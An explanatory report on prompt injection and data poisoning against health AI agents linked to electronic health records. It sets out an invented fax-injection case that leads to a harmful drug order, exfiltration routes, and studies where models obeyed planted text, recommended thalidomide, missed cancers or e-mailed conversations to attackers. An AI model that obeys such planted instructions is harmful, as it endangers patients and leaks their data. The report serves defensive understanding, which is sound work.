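# Cybersecurity of AI agents connected to health records: prompt injection, data poisoning and security requirements

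## What is a health AI agent, and what is it connected to?

A health AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a health-care task over several steps and can act through other software. A large language model is a statistical model that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. The model alone only returns text, but an agent can look up a patient's earlier results, order a test, move an appointment or send a message, and it chooses at least some of those steps itself.

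The security of these agents has become a subject of its own because they read text from many people and can act on it. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the operator meant it as data or the sender has no right to give instructions. It is direct when the person talking to the agent types it, and indirect when it is in material the agent later reads, such as a referral letter or a web page. Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in a model's training data, in the documents it retrieves or in its memory. A false dose in a library of guidelines can be enough, even without any instruction. Researchers who test these attacks report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal as the study defines it. The harder tests assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to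 get past it.

### From chatbot to agent

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains agents by starting with simpler uses of a language model. In the simplest, a person sends one prompt and the model returns one answer. A chatbot repeats this exchange, sending the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, then waits for the person to write again. An agent adds an orchestration layer, which is software that runs a loop. It keeps a record of the task's progress, sends that record to the model and requests the next step. The model may answer with a tool call, a structured request by which an agent makes other software do something, such as fetch a chart or file an order. The orchestration layer carries out the call, adds the result to the model's next input and requests another step. The loop ends when the task is complete or the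 system hands the case to a human.

One of their design sketches, which they stress is not a deployed system, follows a laboratory policy that every new colorectal cancer needs a particular protein stain before the final report goes out. The agent reads the pathologist's draft diagnosis. If it recognises a colorectal cancer, it searches the patient's history for an earlier one, and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it checks whether the draft already contains the stain result. If not, it calls an ordering tool, puts the case on a waiting list and returns it to the pathologist once the result is in. A small file holds the current state of the case, and a fixed table lists which state may follow which, so the model cannot freely choose the order of the steps. However, it does interpret the free text that starts the sequence. The hospital's instructions, the draft report and the search results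 all reach the model as text in one input, and prompt injection exploits this.

Older clinical software follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. A conventional program for distributing biopsies might send every third case to the next free pathologist. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent for the same job that also monitors an inbox. When a colleague writes that a doctor has an emergency dental appointment and that someone else should take her urgent cases, the agent proposes a reassignment, checks it against the department's rules, and either carries it out or asks a supervisor. The conventional program could not do this, but an e-mail's wording could not manipulate it either, because it does not interpret e-mail. Ngo and colleagues recommend the conventional program where inputs are stable and the rules fixed, because it is safer,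 cheaper and more predictable.

Definitions of "agent" vary. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has any one of four features: steps that depend on the output of earlier steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory kept from one step to the next, or several modules that divide the work. Asking a general-purpose model a medical question does not qualify. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that also requires a degree of autonomy in pursuing a clinical or health-management goal, and it places only 12 of the 58 sources it reviews in the core agentic group. Any count of agents in use therefore depends on the definition. A program that only turns a recorded consultation into a draft note is not an agent under either definition,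 though vendors may well sell it as one.

### What the agent can reach

The most important connection is to the electronic health record (EHR), the system in which a clinic or hospital keeps patient charts, orders and messages. More than 99% of US non-federal acute care hospitals had a certified EHR by 2024, according to figures from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology reported in Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*. Other software reaches the record through an application programming interface (API), which the American Hospital Association (2026) defines in its hospital information technology survey form as code that lets applications exchange information. The common standard for these interfaces in health care is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). FHIR divides a chart into units of a fixed form, so an allergy or a laboratory result has the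 same structure for every program that requests it. An agent with FHIR access can, for instance, request one patient's potassium values, or write a new entry if the hospital permits it.

Ngo and colleagues report that health systems have implemented such interfaces unevenly, and that much of what a laboratory agent would need, such as work queues and assignment rules, is often not available through them. They expect vendors of laboratory systems to build agents into their own products first. These agents use the vendor's existing security and audit systems, but the customer sees less of how they work and can change less.

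Before a record system answers a request, it has to establish who is asking and what that party may do. It usually does this with an access token, a string of characters that the requesting software presents and that stands for a set of permissions. A token might allow reading but not writing, or cover one patient's chart but not the whole ward's, and it normally expires. Hospitals can use tokens to apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. According to Ngo and colleagues, the potential harm from a tool is proportional to the scope of its permissions. An agent that works under a physician's login can do whatever the physician can. A token shows that a request comes from an approved program but not why the program made it, so a request from an agent that somebody has misled looks the same to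 the record system as any other.

Connectors link the model to systems like these. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an attempt to standardise how models discover and use outside tools and data. In outline, a small program wraps a system such as a scheduling database and gives the model a list of functions to choose from, with a description of each. A hospital therefore does not have to write a separate link for every pairing of agent and system. It also means that whoever writes the connector supplies some of the text the model reads.

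Retrieval means looking up documents in a library and adding them to the model's input before it answers. In a pathology department, the library might hold earlier reports, reporting rules and the local testing policy. Updating a library is cheaper and faster than retraining a model, and the system can show the reader which passages an answer came from. Retrieval reduces errors on specialised questions but does not eliminate them. Many agents also load written task instructions, sometimes called skills, that specify what to gather, which tools to use and when to stop for a human. A person who can edit the library or the skills can change what the agent does without altering the model.

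Agent memory is the set of notes or past cases that an agent stores and consults in later sessions. It differs from the record of a single task, which the system can discard when the task ends. Memory lets an agent recall a clinic's preferences, but it can also carry an error or a planted note into later sessions.

Messaging lets many more people put text into the system. In 2024, 92% of US hospitals offered patients secure messaging with their providers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. The American Hospital Association's form also includes questions about whether patients can submit their own data, such as blood glucose readings, and import records from other organisations into the portal. An agent that drafts replies to patients must read what they write, and one that summarises a chart may read documents from institutions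 that its hospital has never vetted. If an agent is also connected to ordinary e-mail or web search, it may read text from anyone with an e-mail address or a website.

Finally, some agents connect to other agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. Xu and colleagues describe EHRFlow, in which several agents split a physician's request into smaller analyses of patient data, and CARE-AD, in which specialised agents each read a patient's notes over the years for signs of conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and pool the results.

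### How many hospitals use agents

The figures now in circulation come mostly from a 2026 survey by Imprivata, a company that sells software for managing access to hospital systems. The research firm Vanson Bourne polled 250 US health-care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* reports that 28% said their organisation had deployed agents, 44% that it was running pilots, and another 21% that it expected to deploy within a year. The 72% in the headline is the share of respondents who said that agents "occasionally" go into use without formal IT approval. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) applies the finding more broadly, to "AI tools or agents". Since 72% is far more than the 28% with agents in production, many of these respondents must have had pilots or other tools in mind.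 Imprivata also has a stake in the result because it sells a product that registers AI agents, brokers short-lived tokens for them and discovers unmanaged ones.

Other surveys found about as many pilots but much less live use. In Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness*, based on research with The Health Management Academy, 43% of responding health executives reported pilots or tests, 3% reported agents in live workflows, and a third had no plans for the next one to two years. Microsoft also sells AI tools, so commercial interest alone does not explain the gap between 3% and 28%. The gap may partly reflect the months between the two surveys (Microsoft's research appeared in January 2026), the choice of respondents, and what each respondent counted as an agent. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, the market-research firm KLAS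 interviewed or surveyed 3,370 people at 1,742 organisations during 2025. Only 17 of them mentioned agentic AI, and one organisation reported current use. That is probably an undercount if KLAS relied on respondents to raise the subject.

A much higher figure from Deloitte measures something different. Becker's Hospital Review's *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment* reports that 61% of 100 technology executives, half at health systems and half at health plans, were already building or implementing agents in September 2025. By Deloitte's own wording, the 61% also includes organisations that had only secured a budget.

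Independent researchers have so far measured hospitals' use of generative AI, the broader class of programs that produce text or images, rather than agents. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey, weighted to represent the country, and found that 77% used generative AI. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations (73%), while 42% generated messages for the patient portal and 30% generated prior authorisations, the requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. Some 61% had generative AI integrated with the EHR. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put the comparable figure for 2024 at 31.5%. Most US hospitals therefore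 already have a generative model working inside the record system, whether or not it can act there. The association's 2026 survey form covers agents directly for the first time, with a scheduling agent as its example, and the answers should settle much of the disagreement among the vendors' surveys.

The named examples are mostly administrative. Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, told Becker's Hospital Review (*Health systems scale AI agents*) that one agent had sorted more than 150,000 internal IT incidents in five months and that others cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but has not yet extended them beyond those departments. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Administrative agents can still be worth attacking because those that handle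 appointments or insurance claims may have access to patient data.

### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists usually classify harm by which of three goals it violates. One is confidentiality, which means that only people with a right to the data can see it. An agent can breach confidentiality with no attacker involved. In 2024, as Bettelheim recounts, a meeting assistant made by Otter joined a meeting of physicians from an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and e-mailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital.

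Availability means that staff can use a system when they need it. Imprivata's *Securing the Rise of Agentic AI in Healthcare* describes a case in which an agent keeps repeating a failed action, or applies a change to far too many records, and so disrupts scheduling, the pharmacy and the laboratory much as ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) would. The case is a vendor's hypothetical, but it would require only a faulty loop and broad permissions.

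Integrity means that data and orders are correct and that nobody has changed them without authority. If a planted document misleads an agent into deleting a penicillin allergy from a chart, the patient could be given penicillin. Leaking the same chart would seriously and irreversibly harm the patient's privacy, but it would not change the treatment. The danger of a false entry depends largely on how plausible it is. A nurse or an automatic check would catch a body weight of 700 kilograms, but an empty allergy field looks normal because many charts have one.

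A false entry can also spread. Ngo and colleagues warn that an agent may base later steps on an early mistake. Xu and colleagues describe a system, Infherno, that converts free-text notes into FHIR entries. A tool of that kind could turn a false sentence in a note into coded data that other programs rely on, and a summary may then carry the error to the next hospital. Asking a clinician to approve each change helps only if the clinician can see where the proposed change came from and has time to question it. Ngo and colleagues call the approval click "no more than theater" when the reviewer lacks either that information or the time.

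## How can text in a record or web page take over an agent?

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a health AI agent, the sequence might begin with the hospital's instructions, continue with a patient's message and some laboratory results, and end with a letter from another clinic. Nothing in the way the model predicts the next token forces it to treat only the hospital's text as binding. If the letter contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though the hospital had written it.

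### Why a model does not separate instructions from data

Databases have a similar weakness, but programmers know how to remove it. Suppose a hospital's website has a search box for surnames, and the programmer pastes whatever the user types into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then make the database list every patient or delete a table. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by using a parameterised query. They write the command in advance with an empty slot, and the database fixes the structure of the command separately from whatever fills the slot. The database can then only compare the typed text with the surnames it holds, so a typed command won't match any patient.

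In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. He writes that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from because "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, agrees about the mechanism in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that developers can fix both problems in the same way. A parameterised SQL query puts outside text in a separate slot, where the database cannot misread it as an instruction, and a prompt has no equivalent. Developers can mark outside text or train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but these measures only make an attack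 less likely to work. David C therefore expects that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. A model's output also varies between runs, so an attack that fails several times may still work later.

Planted text can mislead an agent without looking like a command. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added misleading passages to medical cases and gave them to systems in which several agents discuss a patient. For a newborn exposed to HIV, the system recommended zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection, when the case had no added passage. When the case included a note citing expert consensus, it recommended only reassurance. Software that searches for commands would miss such a note, and removing every opinion from a chart would also remove the many genuine ones that the agent needs.

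Sakib and colleagues then took the cases in which a system had followed the planted text and asked the same model only to check that text against the patient's symptoms and test results. The model rejected the text in 84–89% of these cases, so missing medical knowledge explains few of the failures. The cases came from written examinations, with the planted text added at the end, so the percentages may not apply to real charts, which are longer and less tidy.

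### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates direct injection with a user who tells a poorly secured hospital system to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV. In an indirect injection, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), an outside source is allowed to give the agent information but has no authority to direct it. The attack works when the model acts as if the source had that authority.

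A direct attacker must have access to the agent, and a hospital can often trace the conversation to a login, whereas an indirect attacker only has to supply a document that the agent will read, and may do so months ahead. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes a scenario in which someone plants text in a patient's notes and it takes effect when a different clinician later makes an ordinary request for a summary. If an agent processes incoming letters automatically, the attack can work without a clinician's request.

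Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its safeguards would normally make it refuse. For example, a user might present a request for unsafe medical advice as part of a novel. Willison distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection because developers who confuse them tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them. The distinction also matters for defence. Health AI agents renew prescriptions and send messages as part of their ordinary work, so an attacker who wants either may not need to ask for anything the model has learned to refuse.

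### Who can write to a health record, and why they might

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) examines who could put text into each input of an application that writes medical reports. A logged-in user could alter the browser's requests. Someone with a staff account, a stolen login or control of a connected system could write in the free-text fields, and an insider could alter the reference library. None of them would need access to the model or the server.

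The table applies the same question to the usual channels through which text reaches a hospital or practice. Most of the motives are inferred from what each writer could gain. There is little direct evidence except for web pages.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Portal messages and uploads | Patients, relatives with access to the account, anyone with a stolen password | A drug or certificate that a clinician would refuse, an earlier appointment, another person's data |
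| Faxed and scanned letters | Other clinics, insurers, pharmacies, anyone who knows the fax number | Prescriptions or referrals that earn the sender money, drugs for resale |
| Records from other institutions | Staff and software there, intruders in their systems | Insurance fraud, concealment of an error, extortion |
| Images | Patients who upload photographs, imaging centres, anyone who can alter the stored file | A changed diagnosis, for example to support a claim for compensation |
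| Web pages | Site owners, and anyone who can post a comment | Sales, a higher place in recommendations, stolen data, amusement |

A portal message can carry a direct injection if the patient is chatting with the agent, or an indirect one if the agent reads the message on someone else's behalf, such as to summarise it for a nurse. Patients may describe their symptoms and ask for a drug, and some have always exaggerated to get one. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* included test scenarios in which injections promoted opioids and red ginseng, which correspond roughly to drug-seeking and product sales.

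The format of a letter affects what an attacker can hide in it. David C describes a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV. That can work in a PDF, because software that extracts the text may also read white letters on a white background. A fax transmits a picture of the page, so white letters disappear. The planted text would have to be visible, perhaps in small print late in a long letter, but staff who use an agent to avoid reading long letters may never see it. The sender's number printed at the top of a fax is weak evidence of origin, since the sender can usually set it.

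Sakib and colleagues point out that progress notes contain text copied from earlier notes and other systems. A planted passage can therefore reappear in a note signed by a clinician who did not write it. Images can also carry instructions. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions in text or images significantly reduced models' accuracy in detecting malignant lesions.

Many of the people known to plant such text on the web are marketers. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, including health services, that were meant to influence an AI assistant's memory. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in where the user normally types, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.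 Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that treats a site as trusted may do the same with strangers' comments on it.

Google's threat analysts searched stored copies of public web pages for known injection patterns. SecurityWeek reports that they found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine promotion and some malicious attacks. Neither search covered patient records, and a search for known patterns would miss a passage written like the expert-consensus note.

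### A prescription renewal, step by step

In this invented case, a medical practice has instructed its agent to renew existing prescriptions if recent blood results are acceptable, and to pass everything else to a doctor. The agent's powers are realistic, since the test environment in *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives agents FHIR tools to read medication orders, laboratory results and clinical notes, and to create medication orders and messages to patients.

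1. A patient writes through the portal that her lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, will run out on Friday. She mentions that a pain clinic has sent a letter about her back. Her message is honest, and its arrival starts the agent.
2. The agent calls the tools that read her medication list, blood results and recent documents. The results show that her kidneys work less well than they should, though not badly enough to stop the lisinopril.
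3. The agent opens the letter, which arrived by fax. It has the letterhead of a real pain clinic, but a salesman for a mail-order pharmacy wrote it. Among ordinary paragraphs about back pain, he has planted a passage meant for whatever software handles renewals. He claims that the practice has agreed to add daily diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory drug, that a doctor has already reviewed the kidney results, and that the order should go to his pharmacy along with the renewal.
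4. The practice's rules, the patient's message, the blood results and the letter are now in one input. Under the rules, a new drug needs a doctor's decision, and the salesman has supplied a false report of one. The model produces two tool calls, one to renew the lisinopril and one to order the diclofenac.
5. The orchestration layer sends both calls to the record system with the agent's access token. The token permits new medication orders because the practice used the same permission for renewals. The record system finds a valid token and files both orders.
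6. The pharmacy dispenses the diclofenac. Together with lisinopril, it can cause acute kidney failure, and the patient's weakened kidneys make this more likely.

The salesman had no right to file an order in this record system, so he used the agent's. Security specialists call a program that someone can misuse in this way a confused deputy, because it holds authority on behalf of one party and exercises it for another. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume that an injection could let an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Here, the attacker could file any medication order for any patient the token covers, which is much more than the renewal required.

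*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides such attacks into a precondition, an execution phase and a final impact. Its example also ends with a recommendation for a drug that the patient should not have. In the renewal case, the precondition is that the practice passes unverified letters to an agent that can place orders. Planting the passage takes little technical skill. The attack can still fail if the model ignores the passage, prescribing software flags the combination of drugs, or a pharmacist telephones the practice. A doctor who has to sign the order might also stop it, but would see a common drug with a plausible reason for prescribing it.

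### When an injection becomes a data leak

According to Willison, an attacker can steal private data through an agent that has access to that data, reads text an outsider controls, and can send data out. Such an agent can read a planted instruction, look up a patient's record and transmit it. This attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three. For example, an agent that reads charts and outside letters but cannot send anything might still write a false summary, but the attacker would not receive any patient data.

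Designers can easily overlook a route by which data can leave an agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) lists web requests, e-mail and messaging interfaces. Willison adds image loading and links for the user to click. An image's web address can contain stolen data, which the attacker's server receives as soon as a program requests the image. The renewal agent could also leak data through its messages, since an attacker with a patient account could receive them. Each prescription it sends gives an outside pharmacy the patient's name and some indication of her illness. The mail-order pharmacy would therefore learn something about the patient even though the salesman only wanted a sale.

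In *Prompt injection attacks*, Armitage (2025), a British general practitioner, warns that an attack could expose a practice's entire database, including mental health and safeguarding information on thousands of people. The agent would need access to all of those records. The mechanism is well established outside medicine, where a single e-mail could exploit a flaw, since repaired, in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

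Willison's test covers only confidentiality. An agent that can edit a chart but cannot send data out passes the test, but a planted letter could still lead it to delete an allergy from the chart.

### An experiment with planted web pages

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested web-based attacks on medical agents in *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*. They gave an agent two tools, a web search and an e-mail server, and ran it on seven language models. One set of queries covered subjects that patients or professionals might look up, such as the best hospital for a child with cancer, and another contained clinicians' queries, most often about treatment guidelines. The researchers collected real search results in advance and added their own material to simulated pages in a closed test environment. They tried four attacks and ran each experiment three times.

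To inject false information, the researchers had GPT-4o invent products and services, such as a grant programme for families of children who need organ transplants, and mixed these with the real search results. The attack succeeded if the agent passed the false information on to the user. To manipulate recommendations, they added a sentence to a product's page with praise for the product and a demand to rank it first, then compared the agent's ranking with its ranking for an unaltered copy.

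One attack aimed to steal conversations by planting a request that the agent e-mail the user's earlier exchanges with it to an outside address without waiting for confirmation. The last attack planted an instruction to cite a malicious web address as the agent's source. A user who clicked the link would get a browser window that would not close and that blocked all other work on the computer.

| Model | False information | Manipulated recommendation | Stolen conversation | Malicious link |
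|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 34% | 100% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 18% | 100% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 19% | 39% | 43% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 75% | 36% | no result | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 12% | 34% | 30% |
| OpenAI o1 | 58% | 21% | no result | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 | 30% | 7% | 10% | 24% |

The most serious result was the theft of conversations. With either DeepSeek model, the agent sent the conversation to the attacker in all 471 attempts. The set-up met all three of Willison's conditions because the agent had access to a private conversation, read a page that the attacker controlled and could send e-mail. The attack also required users to have let the agent send e-mail without asking them first.

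The columns measure more than one weakness. The invented grant programme was false content with no instruction attached, so the agent's error was accepting it as true, which overlaps with data poisoning. Manipulated recommendations had the lowest success rates, but where the attack worked, the product rose by an average of 1.8 to 3.5 places, depending on the model. With o1, planted text also brought in 15% of the products that the agent had previously left out, though usually well down the list.

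Qiu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are especially vulnerable. Their figures support this for DeepSeek-R1 but hardly for o1, which passed on false information less often than every other model except Llama 3.2. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, did as badly as DeepSeek-R1 in the theft test, and the paper gives no theft results for either OpenAI reasoning model. Differences in how DeepSeek and OpenAI train their models could explain the results equally well. The researchers attribute Llama 3.2's low rates to its trouble following instructions and using tools, so a low attack success rate can simply mean that a model is not very capable.

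These figures cannot predict how the agents that hospitals might buy today would perform. All seven models date from 2024 or January 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The test agent had no connection to an EHR. The study therefore shows that a web page could steer an agent's answers and e-mails, but it did not measure how often a page could make an agent alter a chart. The planted text was also crude and fixed in advance, and an attacker who revised it after each failure might have done better against the same models.

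## How often do these attacks succeed, and can models learn to resist them?

In published tests on medical tasks, prompt injection often succeeded more than half the time, mostly against models that their developers have since replaced. Developers report much lower rates for some 2026 models, at least for a single attempt. The two sets of rates come from very different tests, and neither measures how often an attack would reach a patient.

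### Simulated patients

South Korean researchers ran 216 scripted conversations between a patient and a language model for *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025). Half contained an injection and half were controls. Each conversation moved from a complaint and a request for treatment to the model's recommendation, a question about safety and follow-up advice. The 12 scenarios ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

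The researchers' software added the attack to the patient's own message when she asked for treatment. In the milder scenarios, the added text tied the product to what the patient had said about herself. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented guidelines or clinical trial summaries. An attack counted as successful if the model's next reply contained an unsafe recommendation. That happened in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed in every attacked conversation. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, failed in 30 of 36 but refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

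In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the models still gave the manipulated advice after the patient asked about safety. The attack explains only part of the result in the opioid scenarios, because the models repeated mildly inappropriate advice in 10 of 36 controls, compared with 18 of 36 attacked conversations.

The paper's subtotal for scenarios of extremely high harm probably contains a small error. The paper reports 33 successes in 36 conversations, but its table lists five such scenarios, which makes 45 conversations. The counts for "high" and "extremely high" harm seem to be swapped. If so, the success rate for extremely high harm would be 42 of 45, or 93% instead of 92%.

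The 94.4% applies only to small, cheap models. In October 2025 the researchers also tested the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models. Simulated malicious code in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to her first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. In its remaining run, Claude began to follow the injected text and then corrected itself. No model recommended the drug in the control runs. Five runs per model is a very small sample, and a model that followed the instructions only half the time would still do so in all five runs about 3% of the time. Still, the results show that larger models and newer safety training had not solved the problem by late 2025.

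The simulation assumes the attacker has already completed the hardest step, taking control of the patient's browser. Someone with that control can usually change what the browser displays, so he could rewrite the model's answer without injecting anything. The experiment is more useful as evidence that models accept fabricated research, which could also reach them through an uploaded document. The JAMA Network Open study also left out the people who might stop the drug. No clinician oversaw the model, and a real patient would still need a prescription and a pharmacist willing to dispense thalidomide to a pregnant woman. However, the models could only give advice. An agent that can file orders might turn the same mistake into a prescription, whether or not the patient believed the advice.

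### Instructions hidden in cancer images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read images as well as text. The researchers used 18 images of confirmed, clearly visible cancers: three each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and stained tissue. They asked each model to describe the image and planted text telling it to report a healthy organ. They put this text in the written request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. Some of the planted text was tiny or dark grey on black, so that a radiologist might overlook it.

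A model can miss a cancer without any attack, so Clusmann and colleagues defined the attack success rate as the rise in the share of missed cancers. GPT-4o missed 22% of cancers without an injection and 89% with one, a success rate of 67%. Reka Core went from 41% to 92% (51%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 17% to 57% (40%). Claude 3 Opus went from 35% to 70%, but the paper reports a success rate of 33%, slightly less than the difference between the rounded figures.

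This definition favours models that are bad at the task. Reka Core missed 41% of the cancers even without an injection, so its attack success rate could not exceed 59%. Of the cancers that each model found without an injection, GPT-4o and Reka Core each missed about 86% when injections were added, and the two Claude models missed about half.

Less visible text worked as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core but less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers with conspicuous text, 14% with low-contrast text and 35% with no injection. That it missed fewer with low-contrast text than with no injection suggests how much results can vary with so few images. As a defence, the researchers added a sentence to the request reminding the model of its ethical duties. This cut successful injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other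 three models, and neither did using a second copy of the model as a supervisor. Every image contained a cancer, so the experiment cannot show whether planted text could make a model report a cancer in a healthy patient.

### Attack success and clinical harm

A model can obey a planted instruction without endangering anyone, for instance by citing the wrong source for correct advice. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to measure obedience and harm separately. The Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark contains 9,697 cases built from examination questions and questions about medical research. Only 1,226 of these are attacks. In 644, the injection is in the user's question, and in 582 it is in a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update. The rest test how models handle ordinary and ambiguous questions.

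Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, rated each answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4. Lee and colleagues call the share of attacked cases rated 2 or higher the attack success rate, and the share rated 3 or higher the clinical harm event rate. The table gives both rates for six of the 13 models they tested, without any added defence. The last three in the table were trained further on medical text.

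| Model | Direct: attack success | Direct: clinical harm | Indirect: attack success | Indirect: clinical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 83.6% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

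Most successful direct injections also produced serious harm, but with indirect injection the rates of success and serious harm could differ widely. Indirect attacks on Qwen-2.5-72B succeeded in about half the cases, but only 7.8% of its answers reached severity 3. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the gap to answers that had misleading framing, citations or formatting but no dangerous instruction. A defence can also reduce serious harm without lowering the success rate, so a hospital that looked only at the success rate could reject a useful defence. When the researchers told MedGemma-27B to put its system instructions above retrieved text, serious harm from indirect attacks fell from 26.6% to 10.9%, while their success rate stayed at 56.2%.

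The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Each percentage is based on fewer than 70 test cases, so one case changes it by about 1.5 points. The judge's verdict was unreadable in 27% of the attack cases, and Lee and colleagues counted those as unsafe. This could have inflated the higher figures considerably, but it cannot explain Qwen-2.5-72B's low figure of 7.8%. The judge was Qwen-2.5-72B itself, which also helped to build the test cases. Two other models rated the same answers, and they agreed with it in 75% and 78.5% of cases on whether an indirect attack had caused serious harm.

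### Why the rates cannot be compared

The 94.4% for the patient conversations and the 67% for GPT-4o's cancer images are not comparable, because the studies define success differently. Sakib and colleagues use yet another definition. They look only at cases that a system answered correctly before the attack, and count a success when it switches to the answer the attacker chose. Kearns counts any output that moves away from the correct report in the direction the attacker intended, whether the change is a suppressed Covid-19 finding or an extra field. If an agent wrote a correct diagnosis but added a sentence that the attacker asked for, Kearns would count the attack as a success, Sakib and colleagues would count it as a failure, and Lee and colleagues would probably rate the harm too low to count.

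Measured success rates also depend on the strength of the attack. Qiu and colleagues planted web pages with fixed text, the browser attack on GPT-5 used text that the researchers had refined, and Kearns ran each scenario only once per model and workflow. A more vulnerable model can therefore show a lower attack success rate if it was tested against a weaker attack.

A patient is harmed only if someone plants the text, the agent reads it, the model follows it, and nobody notices in time. The risk is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. The studies mostly measure the third step, whether the model follows the text. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this about their indirect attacks. They placed the false document directly in the model's input and did not measure how often a search would have found it.

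### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to make models more resistant by training them to treat some sources as more authoritative than others, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. System messages from the model's developer rank highest, followed by messages from the company that builds an application, the user's messages, and finally the results of tool calls, which include web pages and letters.

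They define the ranking as a procedure for narrowing down the permissible answers. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set that the instructions at level i allow. Starting from the top, the model keeps only the answers that each level also allows, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If no answers would remain, the lower instruction conflicts with those above it, and the model ignores it, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. In the invented renewal case, the practice's rule that a new drug needs a doctor's decision ranks above the fax. If the fax simply demanded an order for diclofenac, no answer could satisfy both, and the model should ignore the fax.

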